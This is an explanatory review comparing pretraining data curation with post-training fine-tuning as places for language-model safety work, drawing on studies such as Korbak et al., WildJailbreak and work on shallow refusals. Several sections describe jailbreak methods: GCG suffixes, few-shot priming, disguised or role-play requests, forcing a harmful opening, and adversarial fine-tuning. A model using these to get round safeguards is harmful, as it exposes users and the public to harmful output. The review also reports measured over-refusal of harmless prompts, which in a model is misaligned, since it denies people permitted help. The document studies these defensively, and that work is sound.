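# Pretraining data curation versus post-training fine-tuning as places for AI safety interventions

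## The stages of training and the tests of a safety intervention

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, it learns from trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. It can then continue almost any kind of text, including kinds that nobody wants from a product, such as abuse, fraud scripts and protocols for handling dangerous pathogens. Post-training uses much less data to turn the model into an assistant. Most developers do their safety work during post-training, largely by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal et al., 2026) describes a shift in research towards pretraining, where developers can still change the text that the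 model learns from.

### From raw text to assistant

Few developers publish their training data, so the stages are easiest to follow in an open model. The Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions of Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each step.

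Pretraining came first and was by far the largest stage, at up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the aim of pretraining as a quantity to maximise. With a minus sign in front, it becomes the usual next-token loss, which training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

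Here θ is the model's parameters, D is the body of training documents, and the probability inside the logarithm is the one the model assigned to the actual next token, given everything before it. A token assigned a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one assigned 1/100 adds 4.6. The formula doesn't measure truth or decency, so the model lowers its loss on a page of fraud instructions the same way it does on a page about photosynthesis, by getting better at predicting the text.

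Midtraining keeps this loss but changes the documents. Olmo 3 was trained on 100 billion tokens of selected text, with a large share of mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 50 or 100 billion that included very long documents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the typical size as 100 to 500 billion tokens and describes the purpose as preparing the model for reinforcement learning rather than teaching it anything new. Safety researchers have used the stage for more than preparation. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines "alignment midtraining" as training a base model, generally before any fine-tuning, on ordinary-looking documents that carry facts, rules or motives meant to shape its later behaviour. A base model is one that has not yet had post-training, so it continues text but does not reliably answer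 questions.

Post-training is everything after that. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which each example is a prompt p with a response r that the developer wants. The logarithms stay, but only the response counts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(p,r) \sim D'}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(r_t \mid p, r_{<t})\right]$$

*TrajLong* (2026), a study of training for long documents, computes the loss on every token during midtraining, but only on the assistant's reasoning, replies and tool calls during SFT. This difference matters for safety because a model learns to write the harmful requests in its pretraining documents, but learns only to respond to those in its SFT prompts.

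Preference tuning takes a prompt with two responses, one marked as better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses instead of imitating a set text. A scorer grades them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer may be another model trained on human choices, or a program that checks whether the answer is right. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a lecture at Cornell University, Lambert (2026) sorts post-training into these methods but adds that recipes have changed more in the past year than in the previous three. SFT no longer reliably comes before RL. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open model family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the developers trained five specialist models with RL, merged their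 parameters into one model, and did SFT last.

The training stages differ enormously in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) collects the token counts for the smaller Olmo 3 and for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model. The table's third row comes from *K2-Horizon* and excludes reinforcement learning.

| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training |
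|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion (97%) | 150 billion (2%) | 45 billion (0.7%) |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion (71%) | 3.2 trillion (28%) | 37.5 billion (0.3%) |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion (87%) | 1.9 trillion (11%) | 330 billion (2%) |

Token counts are a poor guide to compute. Lambert cites an estimate that RL now takes more than half of the compute at the largest laboratories. Developers also disagree about where one stage ends and the next begins. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, counts midtraining on about 60 billion tokens as the first step of post-training.

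### What each intervention does with one harmful page

Suppose the web crawl for pretraining picks up a forum post in which someone explains how to trick pensioners into revealing their bank passwords and mocks those who fell for it. The web has many such posts. A developer may object to the method, the attitude, or both.

The developer first has to find the fraud post. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 pages that a stronger model had labelled. They ran it alongside a second, larger classifier and gave each page the worse of the two scores, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 5. The fraud post would probably score 4 or 5.

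The simplest response is to filter the data, deleting the post before the model sees it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for biology text that might help someone build a weapon. Its filter checked each document against a list of technical terms. In the fuller version of the pipeline, documents with two or more matches went to a classifier, which determined whether to remove them. This filter would miss the fraud post, because a filter removes only what its builders thought to look for.

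Tagging keeps harmful text in the pretraining data but marks it. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker, meaning roughly "potentially unsafe content", at random positions amounting to 5% of a harmful text's length. The model learns to expect the marker around such text by predicting it like any other token, so the loss function doesn't need to change. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and, at each step, discards the half after which the marker is most probable.

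Rewriting keeps a page's subject but changes how it is presented. One real page in the data of Maini and colleagues showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with almost nothing else except an invitation to comment. A small language model turned it into a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. The fraud post might have been rewritten as an article on how such callers operate if it had scored lower. For pages that scored 4 or 5, the researchers instead wrote dialogues in which one speaker asks for the kind of content on the page and the other refuses and explains why. They also turned those dialogues into short educational articles with a moral.

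A developer can also leave the post in the data and add other text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and choose well. The equivalent here would be a news story about an assistant that turned down a request for a phone script. A developer can add such documents during midtraining as easily as during pretraining.

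After pretraining, the developer can no longer remove a harmful post from the data the model learned from, and works on the model's responses instead. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on safe responses pairs a request such as "write me a script for getting a bank password" with a refusal, perhaps with an offer to explain how to spot the trick. Preference tuning compares that refusal with a working script and marks the refusal as better, and reinforcement learning (RL) gives the refusal the higher score. Red-team data cover disguised requests, such as those from a user who claims to be a novelist in need of realistic dialogue or a trainer of bank staff who wants an example. People or other models write these prompts to provoke harmful output, and the developer adds labels or safe responses.

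Circuit breaking is a post-training method that can use the text of the post. It runs the model on harmful passages and trains small add-on matrices until the internal activations (the numbers that pass between the network's layers) are at right angles to their original directions. This is meant to disrupt whatever the model would have done with the harmful text. On harmless passages, the training keeps the activations close to what they were.

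### Knowledge and disposition

Deleting a post from the pretraining data affects what a model knows, while training the model to refuse affects its disposition, or what it tends to do. Knowledge and disposition can vary separately. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which had learned little about dangerous biology, still answered questions about it when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. In experiments by Baines and colleagues, a little contrary fine-tuning could stop a model from following a rulebook that it still recited and endorsed.

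O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why filtering worked for the biology knowledge they targeted but had worked less well for toxic text in other researchers' studies. They suspect that precise technical facts enter a model through a small subset of documents, which a filter can catch. A tendency to be abusive, or to go along with a harmful request, needs no precise knowledge, so removing the worst examples may not remove it.

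A base model already has dispositions before post-training makes it an assistant. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad behaviour that the model draws on when a prompt tells it to act as a particular character, such as an AI assistant.

### The tests

The most direct test is to send the model harmful requests in plain words and measure the share it complies with, called the attack success rate. Another model usually judges the responses. Base models continue text rather than converse, so Maini and colleagues rewrote standard requests as the openings of harmful passages and checked whether the model carried on. Tice and colleagues measure disposition with 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. Exam questions test knowledge, but they can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the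 four answers scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons, so they cut the test down to questions where such shortcuts fail.

Adversarial prompts make the same requests in a form designed to get past the safeguard. People write some of these prompts, and algorithms generate others. Several of the studies use GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens, often gibberish, to add after the request so that the model is more likely to comply. An easier method is to put several worked examples before the question, so that answering looks like the natural continuation.

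Benign fine-tuning tests whether a safeguard survives ordinary use. The researcher trains the finished model on harmless data and repeats the safety tests. Maini et al. and Sam et al. both use GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. This training resembles what a customer does when adapting a model to a narrow job, without intending to make it more or less safe.

Adversarial fine-tuning tests whether an attacker could restore harmful behaviour by training the model further. This is the central worry for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train. The tester trains the model on harmful material and measures how quickly the behaviour or knowledge returns. Tamper resistance is the amount of such training, in steps or tokens, that the safeguard withstands. O'Brien and colleagues tested up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Any such figure depends on the strength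 of the attack, because a better one might need far less training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of model and attack and kept the most harmful result. It accepted only results in which the model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen by no more than a tenth, since a model that complies with every request but has lost its general ability is of little use to an attacker.

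Researchers also test whether the intervention damaged the model's general capability, using standard benchmarks in reasoning, mathematics and factual recall. O'Brien and colleagues scored ordinary high-school and college biology separately, because an imprecise filter would do harm there. Another kind of damage is over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests. Harder tests for over-refusal use requests that only sound dangerous, and a judge classifies the replies as helpful, unhelpful, partly refused or refused.

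A linear probe tests whether a model's activations distinguish harmful text from safe text. The researcher feeds the model passages labelled safe or harmful, records the vector of activations h at some layer, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for harmful passages and low for safe ones. Sam and colleagues report the probe's performance as an AUC, the chance that a random harmful passage scores above a random safe one; guessing would give 0.5. A high AUC means that the activations separate the two kinds of text along a single direction, but not that the model acts on the difference.

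An intervention can do well on one of these tests and badly on another because they measure different things. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Maini and colleagues found that models with very different pretraining all looked safe straight after safety fine-tuning, and differed only after further fine-tuning on mathematics problems. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking stopped models from using a dangerous passage in the prompt, which filtering could not do. But circuit breaking wore off quickly under fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on filtering, probably because a filtered model has little hidden knowledge for later training to bring back, while circuit breaking covers up knowledge that is still there.

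### Early lessons and late lessons

Two intuitions about timing run through this research, and they pull in opposite directions.

One argument for intervening during pretraining is that what a model learns early is more deeply embedded. Later training builds on it, and pretraining supplies most of the text. Maini and colleagues call their version the "Outer Onion Hypothesis": post-training can peel away a risk near the surface of a model's behaviour, but a risk absorbed early in pretraining lies at the core. A related idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to make precise, holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that post-training only brings it to the surface. If that is right, a refusal learned in the last fraction of a percent of training is only a shallow change to the model.

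The other intuition is that later training has more influence on a model's final behaviour. Every stage adjusts the same parameters, and the developer does no further training that could undo the final stage. Late data can also address the behaviour directly, in the format people will use. Tice and colleagues found that synthetic documents about AI changed a base model's behaviour most when added near the end of its training. Sam and colleagues also raise the possibility that safety data introduced too early could interfere while a model is still learning how language works.

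With an open-weight model, of course, the developer's last stage need not be the last one. Whoever downloads it can add another.

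## The same feedback in pretraining and in fine-tuning

To test whether feedback has a deeper effect early in training than late, researchers need to give different models the same feedback at different times. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. Some of their models got feedback on every token of pretraining, and others got the same feedback only in the last half or the last tenth. The models had 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2 of 2019, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the number used to train Olmo 3. Later work on safety in pretraining still cites the result.

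The "human preferences" in the title are scores produced by software, with a different program for each of three tasks. For toxicity, a classifier called Detoxify estimated the probability that each sentence was toxic. For personal information, a detector counted items such as names, email addresses and phone numbers per character of text. For Python style, a checker counted violations of PEP 8, Python's standard style guide, per character. The reward R is the negative of this score, so cleaner text has a higher reward. The first two tasks used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, an open collection of text, and the third used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub.

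### Ways to train on a score

Korbak and colleagues split each document x into segments x¹ to xⁿ, which are sentences in prose and lines in code. Ordinary pretraining maximises log P(x), the negative of the next-token loss.

Filtering does the same, except that a document contributes nothing unless its average reward is above a threshold t:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}}(x) = \begin{cases} \log P_\theta(x) & \text{if } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R(x^i) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

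The researchers kept only the best-scoring quarter of the documents, so the model trained on them about four times to reach the same number of tokens.

Conditional training throws nothing away. It places a control token cⁱ in front of each segment, a "good" token if the reward reaches the threshold and a "bad" token if it doesn't, and then trains on the result in the ordinary way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x) = \log P_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots, c^n, x^n)$$

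Unlikelihood training goes further and trains the model away from bad segments, token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x) = \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) > t} \log P_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) \le t} \sum_{j} \log\left(1 - P_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{<i}, x^i_{<j})\right)$$

The constant α sets the weight of the second part. If the model gives a token in an insult a probability of 0.5, that token contributes log(1 − 0.5), or −0.69. At a probability of 0.01 it contributes −0.01, so making the insult less likely raises the total.

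Reward-weighted regression keeps the ordinary objective but multiplies each segment's term by exp(R(xⁱ)/β). For toxicity, the researchers set β to 1, so a sentence certain to be toxic still counted 37% as much as a perfectly clean one. This mild penalty may be part of why the method did poorly. Advantage-weighted regression, a variant that first subtracts the model's predicted reward, also did poorly.

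### One insult through conditional training

Take a blog post with two sentences: "The 7.40 was late again" and "Whoever wrote this timetable is a moron." Suppose Detoxify gives them toxicity probabilities of 0.0004 and 0.97. The threshold was about 0.00056, so the first sentence gets the good token and the second gets the bad one. Writing g and b for the tokens and s₁ and s₂ for the sentences, the model learns to maximise

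$$\log P(g) + \log P(s_1 \mid g) + \log P(b \mid g, s_1) + \log P(s_2 \mid g, s_1, b)$$

The last term rewards the model for predicting the insult, much as ordinary pretraining would, but always right after the bad token. To generate text, the researchers start the model with the good token. For toxicity and personal information, they also set the probability of both control tokens to zero so the model can't switch to the bad one halfway through.

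Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, describes this as Bayesian conditioning:

$$P(x \mid g) \propto P(x)\,P(g \mid x)$$

The first factor is how common a text is on the web, and the second is how likely the scorer is to pass it. An insult that is very common on the web can still end up improbable because the scorer is unlikely to pass it.

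The bad token covered a lot of harmless text, because only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good token, as the researchers explain in the comments on their post about the work on the forum LessWrong, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. In "bad" mode the models tended to write toxic text, but not all the time.

### Feedback throughout pretraining

Korbak and colleagues tested each finished model by drawing 4,096 samples without a prompt and scoring them with the same program that had supplied the reward. Average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, a drop of more than 90%. Filtering usually ranked second but ranked first on Python style. Unlikelihood training cut toxicity a lot but barely helped on the other two tasks.

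The methods differed more in their effect on general ability. One measure was GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model separately. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

| Objective | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
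| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training stayed within a point of ordinary pretraining in both columns. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, all the models trained with feedback scored lower than the ordinary one, except that filtering caught up when each model had a hundred attempts per problem.

### Early feedback against late feedback

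To compare early and late feedback directly, Korbak and colleagues took the ordinary models at 50% and 90% of their training and switched the feedback on for the remaining 1.66 billion and about 300 million tokens, respectively. These runs used the same data in the same order as the others. The researchers call this second phase fine-tuning, but it is closer to midtraining because it has no prompts or assistant responses. It was also unusually long. They note that fine-tuning at the time typically took between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget, so late feedback had a much better chance to work here than usual.

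Late feedback still lost on all three tasks, most clearly on toxicity and personal information. For personal information, the scores with conditional training were these (lower is better):

| When the model got feedback | Tokens with feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Last half | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last tenth | about 300 million | 0.0023 |

The paper's results paragraph and the thesis both give "3.3B" for the last row. This must be a slip, since fine-tuning on 3.3 billion tokens would have left none for pretraining. Korbak and colleagues also describe early feedback as two to three times more effective than the 300-million-token run, but the printed scores give a factor of about 1.8.

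The gap was wider when the researchers attacked the models with prompts meant to provoke the unwanted behaviour. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, wrote the prompts. In each round, the researchers gave it four earlier prompts, favouring those that had worked best, and it wrote 20 new ones. On personal information, it took ten rounds to push the model with feedback throughout training to the score that a model with late feedback had after one. Feedback throughout training always beat feedback in only the last tenth, and tended to beat feedback in only the last half.

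No model was safe, though. Scores got worse with every round and showed no sign of levelling off after ten. Some prompts also drew much worse responses than the averages suggest. The best prompt against the ordinary toxicity model drew responses with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the best one against the conditionally trained model. The conditionally trained model did worse on personal information. A list of made-up AOL addresses drew 0.058 detected items per character from it, compared with 0.036 for the best prompt against the ordinary model.

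### Timing or amount

The obvious reading is that feedback works better early. In the LessWrong post, the researchers call this the "Fresh Start Hypothesis", the idea that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. They say they lack strong evidence for it, but support it by noting that language models hold on to their training data even while learning a new task, and that larger models do so more.

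But the models with early feedback also got more feedback overall. In the table above, the model with feedback throughout had twice as many scored tokens as the second and about eleven times as many as the third, and the scores improve with the amount. One would expect this even if timing made no difference. Under conditional training, the rate of unwanted text was still falling when pretraining ended, so a model with only half as much of this training should be worse, whichever half it got. Korbak and colleagues come close to saying this when they conclude that alignment "is closely tied to the quantity of human feedback".

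A cleaner test would keep the number of scored tokens fixed and vary when they appear in training. An appendix plots one such pair of runs for toxicity, with conditional training on the first 1.6 billion tokens in one run and on the remainder in the other, but the researchers don't use it when they discuss early and late feedback. Even this pair doesn't separate the effect of timing from forgetting, because the model with early feedback then spends half its training on unlabelled web text and could forget what it learned.

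Fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage for a reason that had little to do with unlearning. A model that has never seen the control tokens needs time to learn what they mean, and the paper reports a notable drop in both alignment and capability over the first 100 million tokens after the switch. That was a third of all the feedback in the shortest run. A fine-tuning method that needed no new tokens might have done better.

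The experiment leaves out reinforcement learning, the most important late method. Korbak and colleagues tried it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but excluded it because its results did not compete with those of supervised fine-tuning. The weak results may be due more to the small size of the models (124 million parameters), or to the tuning of those runs, than to reinforcement learning itself, which was already the standard way to finish an assistant. The experiment therefore compares a lot of conditional training with a little of it, and doesn't show how either would fare against the usual post-training. In the post, the researchers write that their method is unlikely to produce a usable assistant with as little feedback as reinforcement learning needs, but could reduce how much reinforcement learning a developer has to do.

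When a commenter asked whether the result would hold for models with billions of parameters, the researchers replied that they weren't sure. They said the method kept improving with more data, which they called weak evidence that it would also improve with larger models. A related study also suggests that it might. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining and compared the result with a method that suppresses medical knowledge afterwards. Filtering held up better when they fine-tuned the models on medical text, and its advantage grew with model size, up to 1.8 billion parameters. But that study tested what a model knows, and the result may not carry over to how a model behaves.

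### Control tokens in larger models

Google adopted the method for PaLM 2, its large 2023 model, using control tokens to reduce toxicity. Korbak and colleagues mention that this gave good results even though only a fraction of the pretraining data had tokens. It's hard to learn much more from this case. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open pretraining dataset, reviews what other developers disclosed and finds too little detail about the PaLM 2 method. Maini and colleagues later used a related method, with tags for harmfulness.

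The largest published runs use the idea for quality instead of safety. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents on a five-step scale from "low" to "high" and put the grade in front of the text. For a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, this raised the average over eight benchmarks from 43.1 to 48.7, mostly through gains in mathematics and code. The gain was slightly bigger, from 46.8 to 53.1, when they introduced the grades after 95 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining. A 12-billion-parameter model that had already seen 18 trillion tokens still scored 10 points higher on HumanEval with grades than without, though it lost nearly 5 on another coding test. The benefit shrank only in supervised fine-tuning, to between 0.8 and 1.7 points, which Cui and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning data already being so carefully selected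 that grades add little. The method therefore doesn't seem to have to start at the first token. This may not carry over to toxicity, since a model might have to unlearn abuse in a way that it doesn't have to unlearn bad mathematics.

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) return to safety with a 1.4-billion-parameter model at Meta. A stronger model judges possible continuations of unsafe web text, and the model in training learns from those judgments. This raised an average safety score from 76.9 to 91.1 when training started from an already pretrained model, and from 85.2 to 97.5 when it started from scratch. The two experiments used different training objectives and very different numbers of steps, so these scores don't establish that starting early works better. The from-scratch baseline also wrote far worse text than the pretrained model, which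 probably made it look safer than it was. In another of their runs, a model collapsed into strings of words that were meaningless but safe. Training from scratch on rewritten, safe continuations, with no judge, already reached 96.7.

No study from 2025 or 2026 has come to light that directly repeats the 2023 comparison by giving a larger model the same feedback early and late. The closest is by Sam and colleagues, who trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at the start, after 20% or after 60%. As in 2023, starting earlier also meant more safety data, but this time more was not reliably better: with ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that started at 20% or 60%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the amount matters, and it doesn't favour the earliest possible start either. However, it doesn't count for or against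 the Fresh Start Hypothesis, because these models had trained only on text already rated safe before the safety data arrived. They therefore had much less bad behaviour to unlearn than the late starters of 2023, which had spent at least half of their training imitating the unfiltered Pile.

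## Fine-tuning on red-team data

The 2023 comparison left out the usual practice after pretraining, which is to alternate between red-teaming the model and retraining it. In each round, the developer gathers red-team prompts and labels the model's responses to them. The developer then retrains the model, either on written or sampled safe responses or with a scorer trained on the labels.

### Anthropic's red team of 2022

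Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an early version of the full loop, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The company paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make an AI assistant say something harmful in short conversations. The workers made 38,961 attempts.

The same workers supplied the labels. At each turn they saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to find a failure and gave Anthropic a labelled pair. At the end of the conversation they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Anthropic deliberately didn't define "harmful".

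Anthropic trained a preference model to score responses instead of having people write safe ones by hand. The training data were the pairs of responses from 17,739 of the attacks and separate data on helpfulness. In rejection sampling, the assistant drafted 16 responses and the worker saw only the two that the model scored as least harmful. In reinforcement learning, Anthropic trained the assistant to write responses that got high scores.

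The workers then attacked these assistants, and two others without such training, at sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, without knowing which one they were attacking. The assistants that used rejection sampling were the hardest to break, though Ganguli and colleagues thought this was partly because they gave evasive answers. Larger models trained with reinforcement learning were harder to break than smaller ones, but this trend appears only in the preference model's scores, which those models were trained to maximise, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

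The labels were also noisy. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, the agreement between them and the original attackers was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, or 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had trained on Python. Anthropic's own staff found that asking the assistant to play a malevolent character worked, but the released data doesn't include that attack.

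### WildJailbreak and harmless lookalikes

Language models write most of the examples in newer datasets. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduces WildJailbreak, an open set of 262,000 prompts with responses. The team began with about 17,000 real prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a chatbot with light safety training. GPT-4 identified the tricks in them, such as hiding a request in a joke, and the team sorted these into about 5,700 distinct kinds. Language models then rewrote plain harmful requests using two to seven tricks each. GPT-3.5 wrote refusals to the plain requests, and the team reused those refusals for the disguised versions.

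Nearly half of the prompts in WildJailbreak are harmless. The dataset has about 50,000 plain harmful requests and 83,000 disguised ones, along with 50,000 plain questions that only sound dangerous (such as how to eliminate bacteria when preparing raw sushi) and 79,000 harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 300,000 ordinary examples, with and without parts of WildJailbreak, to find out what each part contributes.

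| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful parts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Plain parts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised parts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

The model mostly learned what its data covered. Training on plain requests did little to prepare it for disguised ones, and when the training data lacked harmless prompts that resembled attacks, the model refused more than half of such prompts. The 1.7% result is optimistic because the test prompts came from the same pipeline as the training prompts. On a separate collection of jailbreaks written by people, training on the full set cut the attack success rate from 66% to 14%, and it hardly changed the model's general ability.

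Older public safety data, including Anthropic's, did much worse. A model fine-tuned on it answered 66% of the plain harmful requests, more than the model with no safety data. WildTeaming suggests this may be because the older sets record which of two responses people preferred, and the preferred response can still be a bad one to imitate.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, chose WildJailbreak prompts for fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct based on how often the model failed on them. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 disguised harmful prompts. The model never failed on 2,607 of them and always failed on only 5. From the rest, the researchers took the half on which it failed most often and paired each prompt with one of the model's own safe responses. Fine-tuning on these pairs cut the attack success rate from 11.5% to 2.1%, but refusals of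 harmless lookalike prompts rose from 22% to 84%. When they added an equal number of harmless lookalikes to the training data, the attack success rate was 5.1% and the refusal rate on harmless lookalikes was 49%.

The over-refusal came from the data, but better data only partly fixed it. The WildTeaming run produced much less of it, perhaps because it started from a base model and mixed the safety data with a lot of ordinary instruction data.

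### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

The strongest recent evidence for post-training comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study in which AI agents did the fine-tuning themselves. Working with Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to fix, including deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants). *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) had already presented an agent that fine-tunes models against a much narrower set of failures, namely sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

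Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it on a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the score and tried again. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's scores on knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score on each was the share of the gap to perfection that training closed:

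$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that went from resisting 40% of jailbreaks to resisting 80% would have closed two thirds of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across the benchmarks. Uneven progress lowers the geometric mean, so closing 90% of one gap and 10% of another gives 30%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give.

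The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking), with jailbreaks at 67% and deception at 82%. More importantly, the best method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in multi-turn conversations with Petri, an automated auditor that tests for bad behaviour. An agent that trained against only one benchmark did not find a method that generalised, which is consistent with what the WildTeaming researchers found when they trained on only one kind of prompt.

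Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety for ideas, and gave each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted one. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, against 20% for the average human proposal. The researchers point out that this comparison is unfair, because the humans got one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. It does suggest that trying many small variations against good tests works very well at this stage. Starting the agents with a human idea made no difference.

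In a further experiment with a much bigger model, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through some, but not most, of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet produced a set of about 2,400 examples. Training on them closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The search selected data by its results on this audit, so the two models are probably further apart in ways the audit doesn't measure.

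Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of these gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Critics of post-training focus on durability. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which argues for alignment during pretraining, calls post-training alignment "fundamentally shallow" and lists refusals that depend on a few opening words, safeguards that wear off and planted behaviours that survive retraining. These problems have different causes, and better fine-tuning data can fix some of them.

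### Refusals a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a response safety training makes a difference. They took 330 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer already written out. At each position k in the answer, they compared the next-token probabilities of a chat model with those of the base model it came from, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

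$$D_{\text{KL}}(k) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here x is the instruction, y is the harmful answer and v runs over every possible next token. The divergence is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities. As a made-up example, suppose only two openings are possible, a refusal and a compliant one. If the chat model gives the refusal a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.1, the divergence is about 2.2. If two words are possible at a later position and the models give one of them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.02.

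For both Llama 2 and Gemma, a family of open models from Google, the divergence was high over the first few tokens of the harmful answer and much lower after that. Safety training had made the chat models very unlikely to begin such an answer, but had barely changed how they would continue one. When given the first five tokens of the harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it harmfully 42% of the time. The Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal. It gave harmful responses to 69% of the instructions, but to only 2% when its response had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

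Qi and colleagues attribute models' failure to recover from a harmful opening to the training data. People who write example responses don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning has the same gap, because a model that always refuses immediately never produces a harmful opening to recover from.

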